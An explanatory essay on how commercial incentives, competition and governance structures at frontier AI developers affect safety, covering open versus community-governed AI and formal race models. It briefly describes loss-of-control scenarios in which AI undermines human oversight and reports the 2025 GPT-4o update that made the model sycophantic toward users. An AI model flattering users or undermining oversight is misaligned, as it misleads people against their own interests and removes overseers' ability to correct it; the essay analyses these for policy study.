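# Corporate incentives and competition in AI development, and the case for community governance

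## Who builds advanced AI, and what open and community-controlled mean

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions or operating a computer on somebody's behalf. A handful of companies build the most capable ones and compete for the same customers and investors. Critics argue that this arrangement makes AI more dangerous than it needs to be. Some propose opening the technology to everybody, or handing control of it to the communities that use it and live with its effects. Openness and community control are different things, though people who favour one often talk as if it came with the other.

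### The companies at the frontier

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Three American companies clearly meet that description at the end of 2026: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Their best models differ very little in capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February.

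That ranking lasted a few weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for programmers, lists new flagship models from all three companies between 9 and 18 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now hold the top two places on Epoch's own index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Other firms have the money to stay close. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), an explainer from bdnews24, names Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX as rivals, and the Chinese company Alibaba released its own flagship during the same ten days in November.

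The list is short mainly because training costs so much. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of a neural network acts on the next, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model. They collect and clean the data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and rewards for good answers, then build it into a product such as a chatbot. The data, staff and computing power for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and answering each customer's question takes more computing power.

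Anthropic's accounts, which were released when the company went public in November 2026, show how this ties a developer to its investors. *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, but also an operating loss of $693 million for those six months. Computing power is the largest expense. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of it from Amazon and about $114.5 billion from Google over seven to ten years, and both are among its top shareholders. bdnews24 puts the total commitment at more than $600 billion, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) puts it at nearly $900 billion. Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computers.

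AI companies spend capital on computing power to train better models. Those models bring in revenue, and the prospect of more revenue attracts more capital. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. A company in this cycle that stopped training for half a year would still owe the payments.

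### Safety, and who pays for it

AI safety is the work of making AI systems less likely to cause harm. Some harm comes from misuse, as when a criminal has a model write malicious software. Some is accidental, as when a system gives false medical advice or goes wrong during an unsupervised task. The most disputed danger is loss of control, a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system to have the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and the opportunity to do so. Some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

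These dangers need separate treatment because a measure that lowers one can raise another. Publishing a model may help outsiders find its faults, but it also gives criminals access to the model.

Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power that a developer spends on making its systems less likely to cause harm. This leaves fewer resources for other work, since a chip running safety tests cannot train the next model at the same time.

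A developer pays for safety work, but other people get much of the benefit. Economists call a cost or benefit to people other than the decision-maker an externality. In a hypothetical example, an extra month of testing would cost a company $50 million in delayed sales and avert an expected $400 million of harm, of which only $20 million would fall on the company through lawsuits and lost customers. A company that considers only its own finances would skip the testing, leaving society $350 million worse off.

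In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) use the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 to show how much damage one organisation's ill-considered decisions can do. They attribute the spill largely to cost cutting by BP. This example doesn't involve a rival, and a company with the whole market to itself would make the same decision.

An AI race is a competition in which arriving first brings a large reward, so each developer gains by moving faster than its rivals. This further discourages caution, because a month of testing both delays sales and increases the chance of losing the reward. Researchers have worked out this effect in formal models of races. But ending the race would leave the externality unchanged.

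### What "open" and "community-governed" mean

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples. Most frontier models are closed, meaning customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back without receiving the model itself. Some companies offer a middle option, letting customers adjust a closed model to their needs without giving them the weights.

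Open-source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data good enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot legally share, but must still describe them. Meta's Llama models fail this test, the news site The Decoder reported, because Meta publishes the weights but keeps the training data private and attaches restrictions.

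The word "open" describes a release better than it describes a company. OpenAI, which sells closed models, published the weights of two models in August 2025. Alibaba is known partly for its downloadable Qwen models, yet TecAdmin lists its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, as closed. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and this gap is called the open-weight lag. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills.

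Decentralised development means that many independent groups develop AI, whether or not they share their results. Fifty start-ups that all keep their models secret are decentralised and closed. Decentralised training, by contrast, is a technique for running one training job on computers in several places. It can help small groups build models, and *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists decentralised computing, small models and open-weight models among the developments that increase the number of builders. A single large company can also use decentralised training, however, without adding to that number.

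Under community governance, the people who use, supply or are affected by an AI system hold decision rights over it. This means they can decide, and not only be consulted on, questions such as which data go into the model, who may use it, whether to release it and when to switch it off. In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) argue for this kind of governance using the older term "commons", a resource that a group maintains and governs together under rules it has made itself. They list open source and democratic control as separate requirements, and they want public buyers to favor community-controlled projects over models that are merely "open-source".

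### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion comes from the word "democratise". Seger and colleagues found AI companies using it for four aims: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of the profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. Only the last is about who decides. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* points out that the word gets its good reputation from a way for groups to make decisions together. A company can hand out tools without sharing any decisions.

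It is clearer to ask how many developers compete, who can obtain the models, and who holds the decision rights. The number of competitors describes the whole industry, so the table shows how each case affects it.

| Case | How many developers compete? | Who can obtain the model? | Who holds decision rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed company: Anthropic, with Claude | One of a few commercial rivals at the frontier | Nobody outside can download it; customers pay for access | The founders and an independent trust, with some government control over release |
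| Company that releases weights: Meta, with Llama 4 | One commercial rival, whose model other developers can build on | Anyone who accepts the licence | Meta |
| Volunteer research collective: BigScience, with BLOOM | One more builder, outside the contest for revenue | Anyone who accepts limits on use; data and code come with the weights | The collective, with a company coordinating and a government paying |
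| Publicly funded model: Apertus, from Switzerland | One more builder, outside the contest for revenue | Anyone | The public institutions that built it; citizens only through the state |

Several parties influence decisions at Anthropic, a closed company, but none of these arrangements gives Claude's users a vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders, by majority vote, direct a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the voting power on key corporate matters, while an independent body elects most of the board. The federal government also has a role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release, and reports a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

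Llama 4 shows that a system can be open without being community-governed. Anyone may copy the model and change the copy, but Meta chose the data and the design and decided to publish. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) calls even open-source models "currently undemocratic" because such choices influence whatever people build on top of them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) considers the same four aims as Seger and colleagues and concludes that open-sourcing does least for influence over governance. Researchers without access to large computing clusters also often cannot afford the "freedom to run the code", as Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) puts it, so permission to use a model may be worth little to them.

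BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, comes closer to shared control. More than 1,000 volunteers built it over a year, with coordination from the AI company Hugging Face and funding from the French government. But the volunteers were AI developers. Full community governance would also give a say to the people a model affects, such as job applicants whose applications a model like BLOOM might one day sort. Public funding, as with Apertus, does not by itself determine who makes decisions about a model.

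AI can also be community-governed without being open. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of people speaking te reo, the Māori language, with its community's consent, and trained an AI model on them. It put the data under a licence meant to stop others from using them against that community. Seger and colleagues make the general point with an AI tool for drug discovery, which can also find new poisons. If asked, the public might well prefer to let a few designated users run the tool and to share out the medicines. Opening the model to everyone would then override that decision.

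Whoever holds the decision rights also cannot always enforce a decision about access. Meta limited the first LLaMA model to researchers and others it approved case by case, but within a week someone had leaked the weights onto a file-sharing network.

### The argument as a chain

The argument for opening AI or putting it under community control runs in four steps:

1. AI companies follow commercial aims.
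2. Competition makes them cut safety effort.
3. Open or community control would remove that pressure.
4. Therefore open or community control would reduce the risk from AI.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail while the others hold. Companies clearly want revenue, but the argument requires that revenue decide what they research and release. That may not hold for Anthropic, for example, which is a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to balance profit against the benefit of humanity. Commercial aims alone also don't imply that competition lowers safety effort. Business customers might pay for reliability, and then rivals would compete on safety too. Settling whether competition lowers safety effort requires a theory of when racing benefits companies, and evidence of how people and companies behave when they race.

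The three questions matter most when the argument moves from competition to the remedy, because "open or community control" covers two proposals. Publishing a model's weights changes who can obtain it, but leaves the publisher with the same rivals, board and computing bills. Community control changes who makes decisions about the model, but a community that needs grants or users, or wants its model to be the best, may still end up competing with other developers.

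Even if the pressure did go away, total risk could still rise if open release added more misuse than the extra safety effort prevented. According to *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic defends its own structure by saying it needs to concentrate control and capital in fewer hands to reduce AI's risks, which is the opposite of the chain's conclusion. The company has an obvious interest in believing this, but that doesn't make it wrong.

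## How commercial aims set research and product priorities

Company accounts, counts of published papers and one badly judged product launch partly show how revenue shapes what AI companies research, publish and release. The rest has to be inferred, because companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power.

### From investors' money to a research agenda

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*. IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* reports that the company's largest expense in the first half of 2026 was computing and infrastructure, which cost $8.95 billion, or about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue.

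The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments fall due within twelve months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $67.8 billion, so sales would have to grow just to cover those payments, before salaries and other expenses. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which could carry it through a bad year or two but could not cover the full $895.4 billion it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers or from new investors who expect the company to attract enough customers.

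Like Amazon and Google, several newer investors are also suppliers. Alongside the public share sale, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of stock privately. All six design, make or rent out AI chips, so they gain from a larger training run whether or not it benefits anyone else.

When a company divides its computing power among teams, those whose work will improve the next product can more easily justify their share. The best-known example of a team without that advantage is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never kept the promise and repeatedly turned down the team's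 requests for chips. This evidence is old and the sources are anonymous, but few other reports describe how computing power is allocated.

A rival's product can redirect staff just as quickly. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* describes internal memos in which OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and its Pulse assistant so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personalised. The episode shows how directly competition for users can set a research organisation's agenda, but it doesn't show that competition displaced safety work, since most of the paused projects were also commercial.

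Commercial aims also shape the longer-term research agenda. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. On his reading, Anthropic's revenue depends on a line of research that safety researchers have long considered especially dangerous.

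Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish their training methods, which are worth less once rivals can read about them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which developers released 80 without their training code and only four with open-source code. Developers may also withhold details because criminals could use them, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind the secrecy.

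### Who does the research, and what it values

Companies did not always dominate the field. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* sets out measurements that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson first published in the journal *Science* in 2023. They followed people, computing power and results separately:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went to industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
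| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Share of the largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of 20 benchmarks on which industry, alone or with universities, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

In 2021 the average industry model for image recognition was 29 times larger than the average academic one. Model size is an imperfect but reasonable proxy for computing power and capability in that period. Universities wanted to keep up but couldn't get enough computing power. Demand for AI chips on Canada's national academic computing platform grew 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years the platform met only a fifth of that demand.

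This split is sharper in the newest figures. Academics wrote 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, and industry wrote 11.5 percent. Yet companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and universities alone produced one. Companies therefore decide almost alone which large systems are built. Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, which favours whoever can afford the largest training runs.

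AI papers with company involvement also attract about twice as many citations as other papers, according to a finding cited in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). In earlier work cited by Brookings, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found that private-sector researchers specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computing power, at the expense of other techniques, research on ethical and social consequences, and applications such as health care.

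Another way to look for commercial influence is to read the reasons papers give for their work. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 of the most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, the field's two most prestigious long-running conferences. They marked the values promoted in each of more than 3,500 sentences. Two annotators independently read 40 percent of the papers. A chapter on the same study in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports their agreement as 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for a judgement of this kind.

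Performance was the most common priority in a study of AI research papers. It appeared in 87 percent of the papers in the study's 2021 version, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). In the published version, 15 percent of papers connected their project to a societal need and 1 percent discussed possible harm. Over the decade studied, the share of papers with at least one company-affiliated author rose from 24 to 55 percent.

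The study can't show that company money produced the values. Many of these papers present general mathematical tools, whose authors may see no particular harm to discuss, and university researchers do much of the citing that made the papers famous. The sample of Birhane and colleagues also ends three years before ChatGPT. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers far more of computer science, but leaves testing whether values go together with funding sources for future work.

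### How much of the research concerns safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as work on safety or reliability. That figure combines companies and universities, and "reliability" includes much work that any software firm would do anyway.

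Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) and on testing before release, while attention to problems that appear once people use a product, such as bias, declined. Gaps in the research included misinformation, medical and financial uses, and features that persuade or addict users. This is roughly what one would expect from commercial incentives, because alignment makes a model easier to sell while a study of addictive features might make it harder. But only companies can examine their unreleased models, so some of the pattern may be sensible specialisation.

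*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked more narrowly at severe risks. It found 80 relevant papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. It found little or nothing on some topics, including the safety of many AI systems interacting with one another.

Paper counts are a weak measure of safety effort because they omit unpublished work and give a two-week experiment the same weight as one that used thousands of chips. A company could show its safety effort directly by publishing the share of its computing power that goes to safety.

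### A product case: the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised nearly anything they typed. The model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth or their own interests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the failure in two posts. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about how the company decided to release the update.

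The trouble began with how OpenAI's software scored the model's answers in this stage of post-training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, and OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each of the update's changes had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

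Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.58. If the two signals are weighted equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.55, so training can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one.

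Before launch, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It gave the favourable user results more weight than the testers' unquantified concerns and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

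OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a release even when the metrics looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also acknowledged that the flattering model had raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

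OpenAI's account never mentions revenue, and thumbs-up ratings don't measure sales, so the case supports a narrower claim. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people has abundant data on what they like in the moment and very little on what is good for them, and its decisions tend to follow the abundant data. The market also helped to fix the mistake, as users complained loudly and the company reversed course within days. That worked because the flattery was obvious. A model that flattered users more subtly might have kept them happy and stayed in service.

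### Legal limits on the profit motive

Directors of an ordinary company must look after its stockholders' financial interests. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even directors who thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum would have breached their duty by refusing such a high price.

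A public benefit corporation gives its directors more discretion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows directors to make a costly safety decision but rarely requires them to. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, generally protects directors who make an informed and disinterested choice that a sensible person could approve. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by a misused model, for example through job loss or identity theft, cannot sue under this rule unless they own that much stock.

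OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, took in investors from 2019 through a subsidiary that capped their profits, and in October 2025 turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation without the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. On paper, this is stronger than the usual requirement that a public benefit corporation's directors balance the two. But nearly the same people sat on both boards after the restructuring, so the foundation's oversight consisted largely of directors supervising themselves. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's share value.

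Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News, the trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself. Other stockholders choose three more, and the co-founders hold a single share that outvotes everybody else in that election. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must agree to that person's appointment or removal. If the founders and the trust disagree, the trust can therefore count on only three of the seven votes, although news reports often say that it elects a majority of the board.

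The trust also cannot give orders to management or dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It can only replace directors and wait for them to act. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees, acting together, overrule the trust. The trust's influence should grow as the founders leave. If, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, and the share disappears when it ends, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

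### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave outside investors very little formal power. They can't outvote the founders, so a hostile fund that wanted faster releases could buy shares for years without winning a vote. Stock-exchange rules also exempt a company controlled this way from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

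The share price also affects the company through its employees, who own stock. Those who aren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. If a delayed model makes the price fall, the people who recommended the delay lose money along with their colleagues. That price reflects an expectation of a great deal of growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's market value after its first day at around $2 trillion, nearly 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic warns in its filing that revenue won't keep growing at its recent pace.

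Some effects of the listing counter commercial pressure. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the sale, which makes it easier to survive a pause. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which should weaken, if not remove, their personal stake in a high share price. As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish its accounts regularly, and Gadinis thinks the questions that follow could restrain it as much as anything in its charter.

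The filing warns investors that the public-benefit purpose may lead Anthropic to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. On listing day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Mowshowitz finds the filing less bold and thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as ruling out an industry-style slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company's structure allows the founders to keep Amodei's promise. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly, and so far no listed company of this size has faced that test.

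### Spending on politics

Companies can also lobby to try to change the rules under which they earn revenue. US law requires them to report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24.4 million for 2024, though that total includes lobbying on other issues, such as privacy and children's online safety, as well as AI.

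Election spending involves much larger sums. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state-level AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Profit alone does not easily explain Anthropic's gift, because safeguards would bind Anthropic too, but critics suspect large developers of favouring rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. The lobbying reports list sums and subjects but not what a company asked for.

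### When customers pay for safety

Commercial aims can also lead companies to fund safety work. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its records loses money if the agent leaks or deletes them, so it has reason to pay extra for a more reliable model. This matters to Anthropic, which had more than 1,900 customers that each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September 2026. Work on making a model follow instructions, resist manipulation and keep secrets helps those customers, and much of it also makes the model safer in the wider sense.

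In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a May 2026 discussion paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease examine when this works. They say that most discussion of commerce and AI security has been about companies cutting corners to release models first. They think who the customers are matters at least as much, and they distinguish four markets.

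Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so selling to them gives a developer the strongest commercial reason to invest in safety and security. Selling to consumers gives a weaker reason, because they usually can't judge how safe a model is and some of the harm falls on other people. A developer can also be its own customer, using its AI to earn money indirectly, for example by targeting advertisements better. In that case no outside buyer inspects the AI, and governments may struggle even to see the risks.

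The GPT-4o update fits the consumer case well, since users in the trial liked it. Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI falls into the fourth category, even though the company's reputation depends mostly on business customers. A developer can therefore face strong demands for safety in the products it sells but almost none in the work that shapes its next model.

CNAS's conclusions are informed judgement rather than measurement, based on published material and dozens of confidential interviews with companies, investors, officials and researchers. CNAS explicitly makes no causal claim about which market structure is safer. Demand from even the most careful customers also does little to prevent harm to third parties. A bank will pay to protect its own records, but it has little reason to pay to stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

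That is why CNAS recommends making developers bear more of the cost through disclosure rules, clear legal liability, insurance and government purchasing. Insurance premiums would reflect risk, so safer developers would pay less. But insurance may not be available for the worst outcomes. Anthropic warns in its filing that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure against, and without insurance a company can pay damages only up to the value of what it owns.

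## How a race makes developers give up safety for speed

Careful customers push a company towards safety, but competition from fast rivals can lead it to give up safety for speed. Researchers have built mathematical models of this competition since 2013. The models are far too simple to estimate the real chance of an AI disaster, but they show which conditions make a race dangerous, and so which changes to the industry might help. The models below treat the race as a single contest, and rivals who race repeatedly, or who can agree to stop, may behave differently.

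### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so any increase in a team's safety level lowers its score by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

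A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A company that would lose nearly all its customers to the winner has high enmity in this sense, even if it feels no hatred.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Real teams might reach it gradually, as each reduces its precautions a little in response to the others.

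Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and call the gap between the best team and the second-best Δ. The best team wins, and its safety level is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a large gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.4, and winning that way would be worth about 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 0.4, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.9, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.45. The second team would therefore overtake, so the leader doesn't go above 0.8.

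With a small gap of 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. The teams are no more reckless by nature than before, but the leader has much less room to be careful before another team passes it.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average danger by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. The table applies their formulas with µ set to 2.

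| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger because a team that dreads losing will accept more risk to win. The number of teams also matters. When nobody knows any team's capabilities, all teams choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by an amount that doesn't depend on n. But the team weighs the extra risk only for the case where it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. Balancing the two gives a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When capabilities are public, extra teams increase the danger because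 the two most capable teams are usually closer in capability in a race of five than in a race of two.

However, adding teams can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the big risks, hoping to make up for their weakness, and if skill matters enough, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 3 percent to 1 percent. When capabilities are public, the same change raises it from about 10 percent to 22 percent.

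The strangest result here is that the race is always safest when teams don't know their relative positions, even though openness between rivals sounds like a good thing. A team that knows it is just behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close.

This finding depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model, using a race between two states for a powerful military technology. When the rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead decides the race. Otherwise, the race is safer when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own.

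Uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason the Americans put speed ahead of safety in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Today's frontier developers appear to be in one of the worse positions in this model. Public rankings show small gaps between them, and the lead has changed hands within weeks. But those rankings cover only released models, so each company knows much less about what its rivals are still training. Research also involves a lot of luck, so giving up a little safety is less likely to decide who wins.

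### Dividing the same resources among more companies

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead ask what happens when more companies share a fixed total of industry resources. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the company down.

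If the industry is split into more companies but its total budget stays the same, each company shifts resources from safety to speed to get ahead of the rest. AGI arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to bring catastrophe. Extra chips or staff can't explain this result, because the total budget is fixed.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical market size, each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, but they race anyway. With fewer companies, each can expect to gain.

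An invented example shows how racing can be rational for each company even when it leaves all of them worse off. Five companies compete to build AGI for a prize worth 100, each with the same chance of winning. AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every company would lose 60, even one that had left the race. Each company's expected share of the prize is 12 (a 20 percent chance of winning, times a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, times 100), and its expected loss from catastrophe is 24 (40 percent of 60). Overall it expects to lose 12, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that quits while the other four continue expects to lose 24, so each does better by staying in the race.

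With two companies and the same risk, each company has an expected prize of 30 and a net gain of 6. The critical size in this example is therefore between two and three companies. In the full model, the risk also rises as companies join, which makes a crowded race even worse.

Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, saying that companies that would be affected by a catastrophe whether or not they joined the race "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. Their calls for regulation could be both sincere and self-interested, because a rule that binds every company lets each one be cautious without falling behind.

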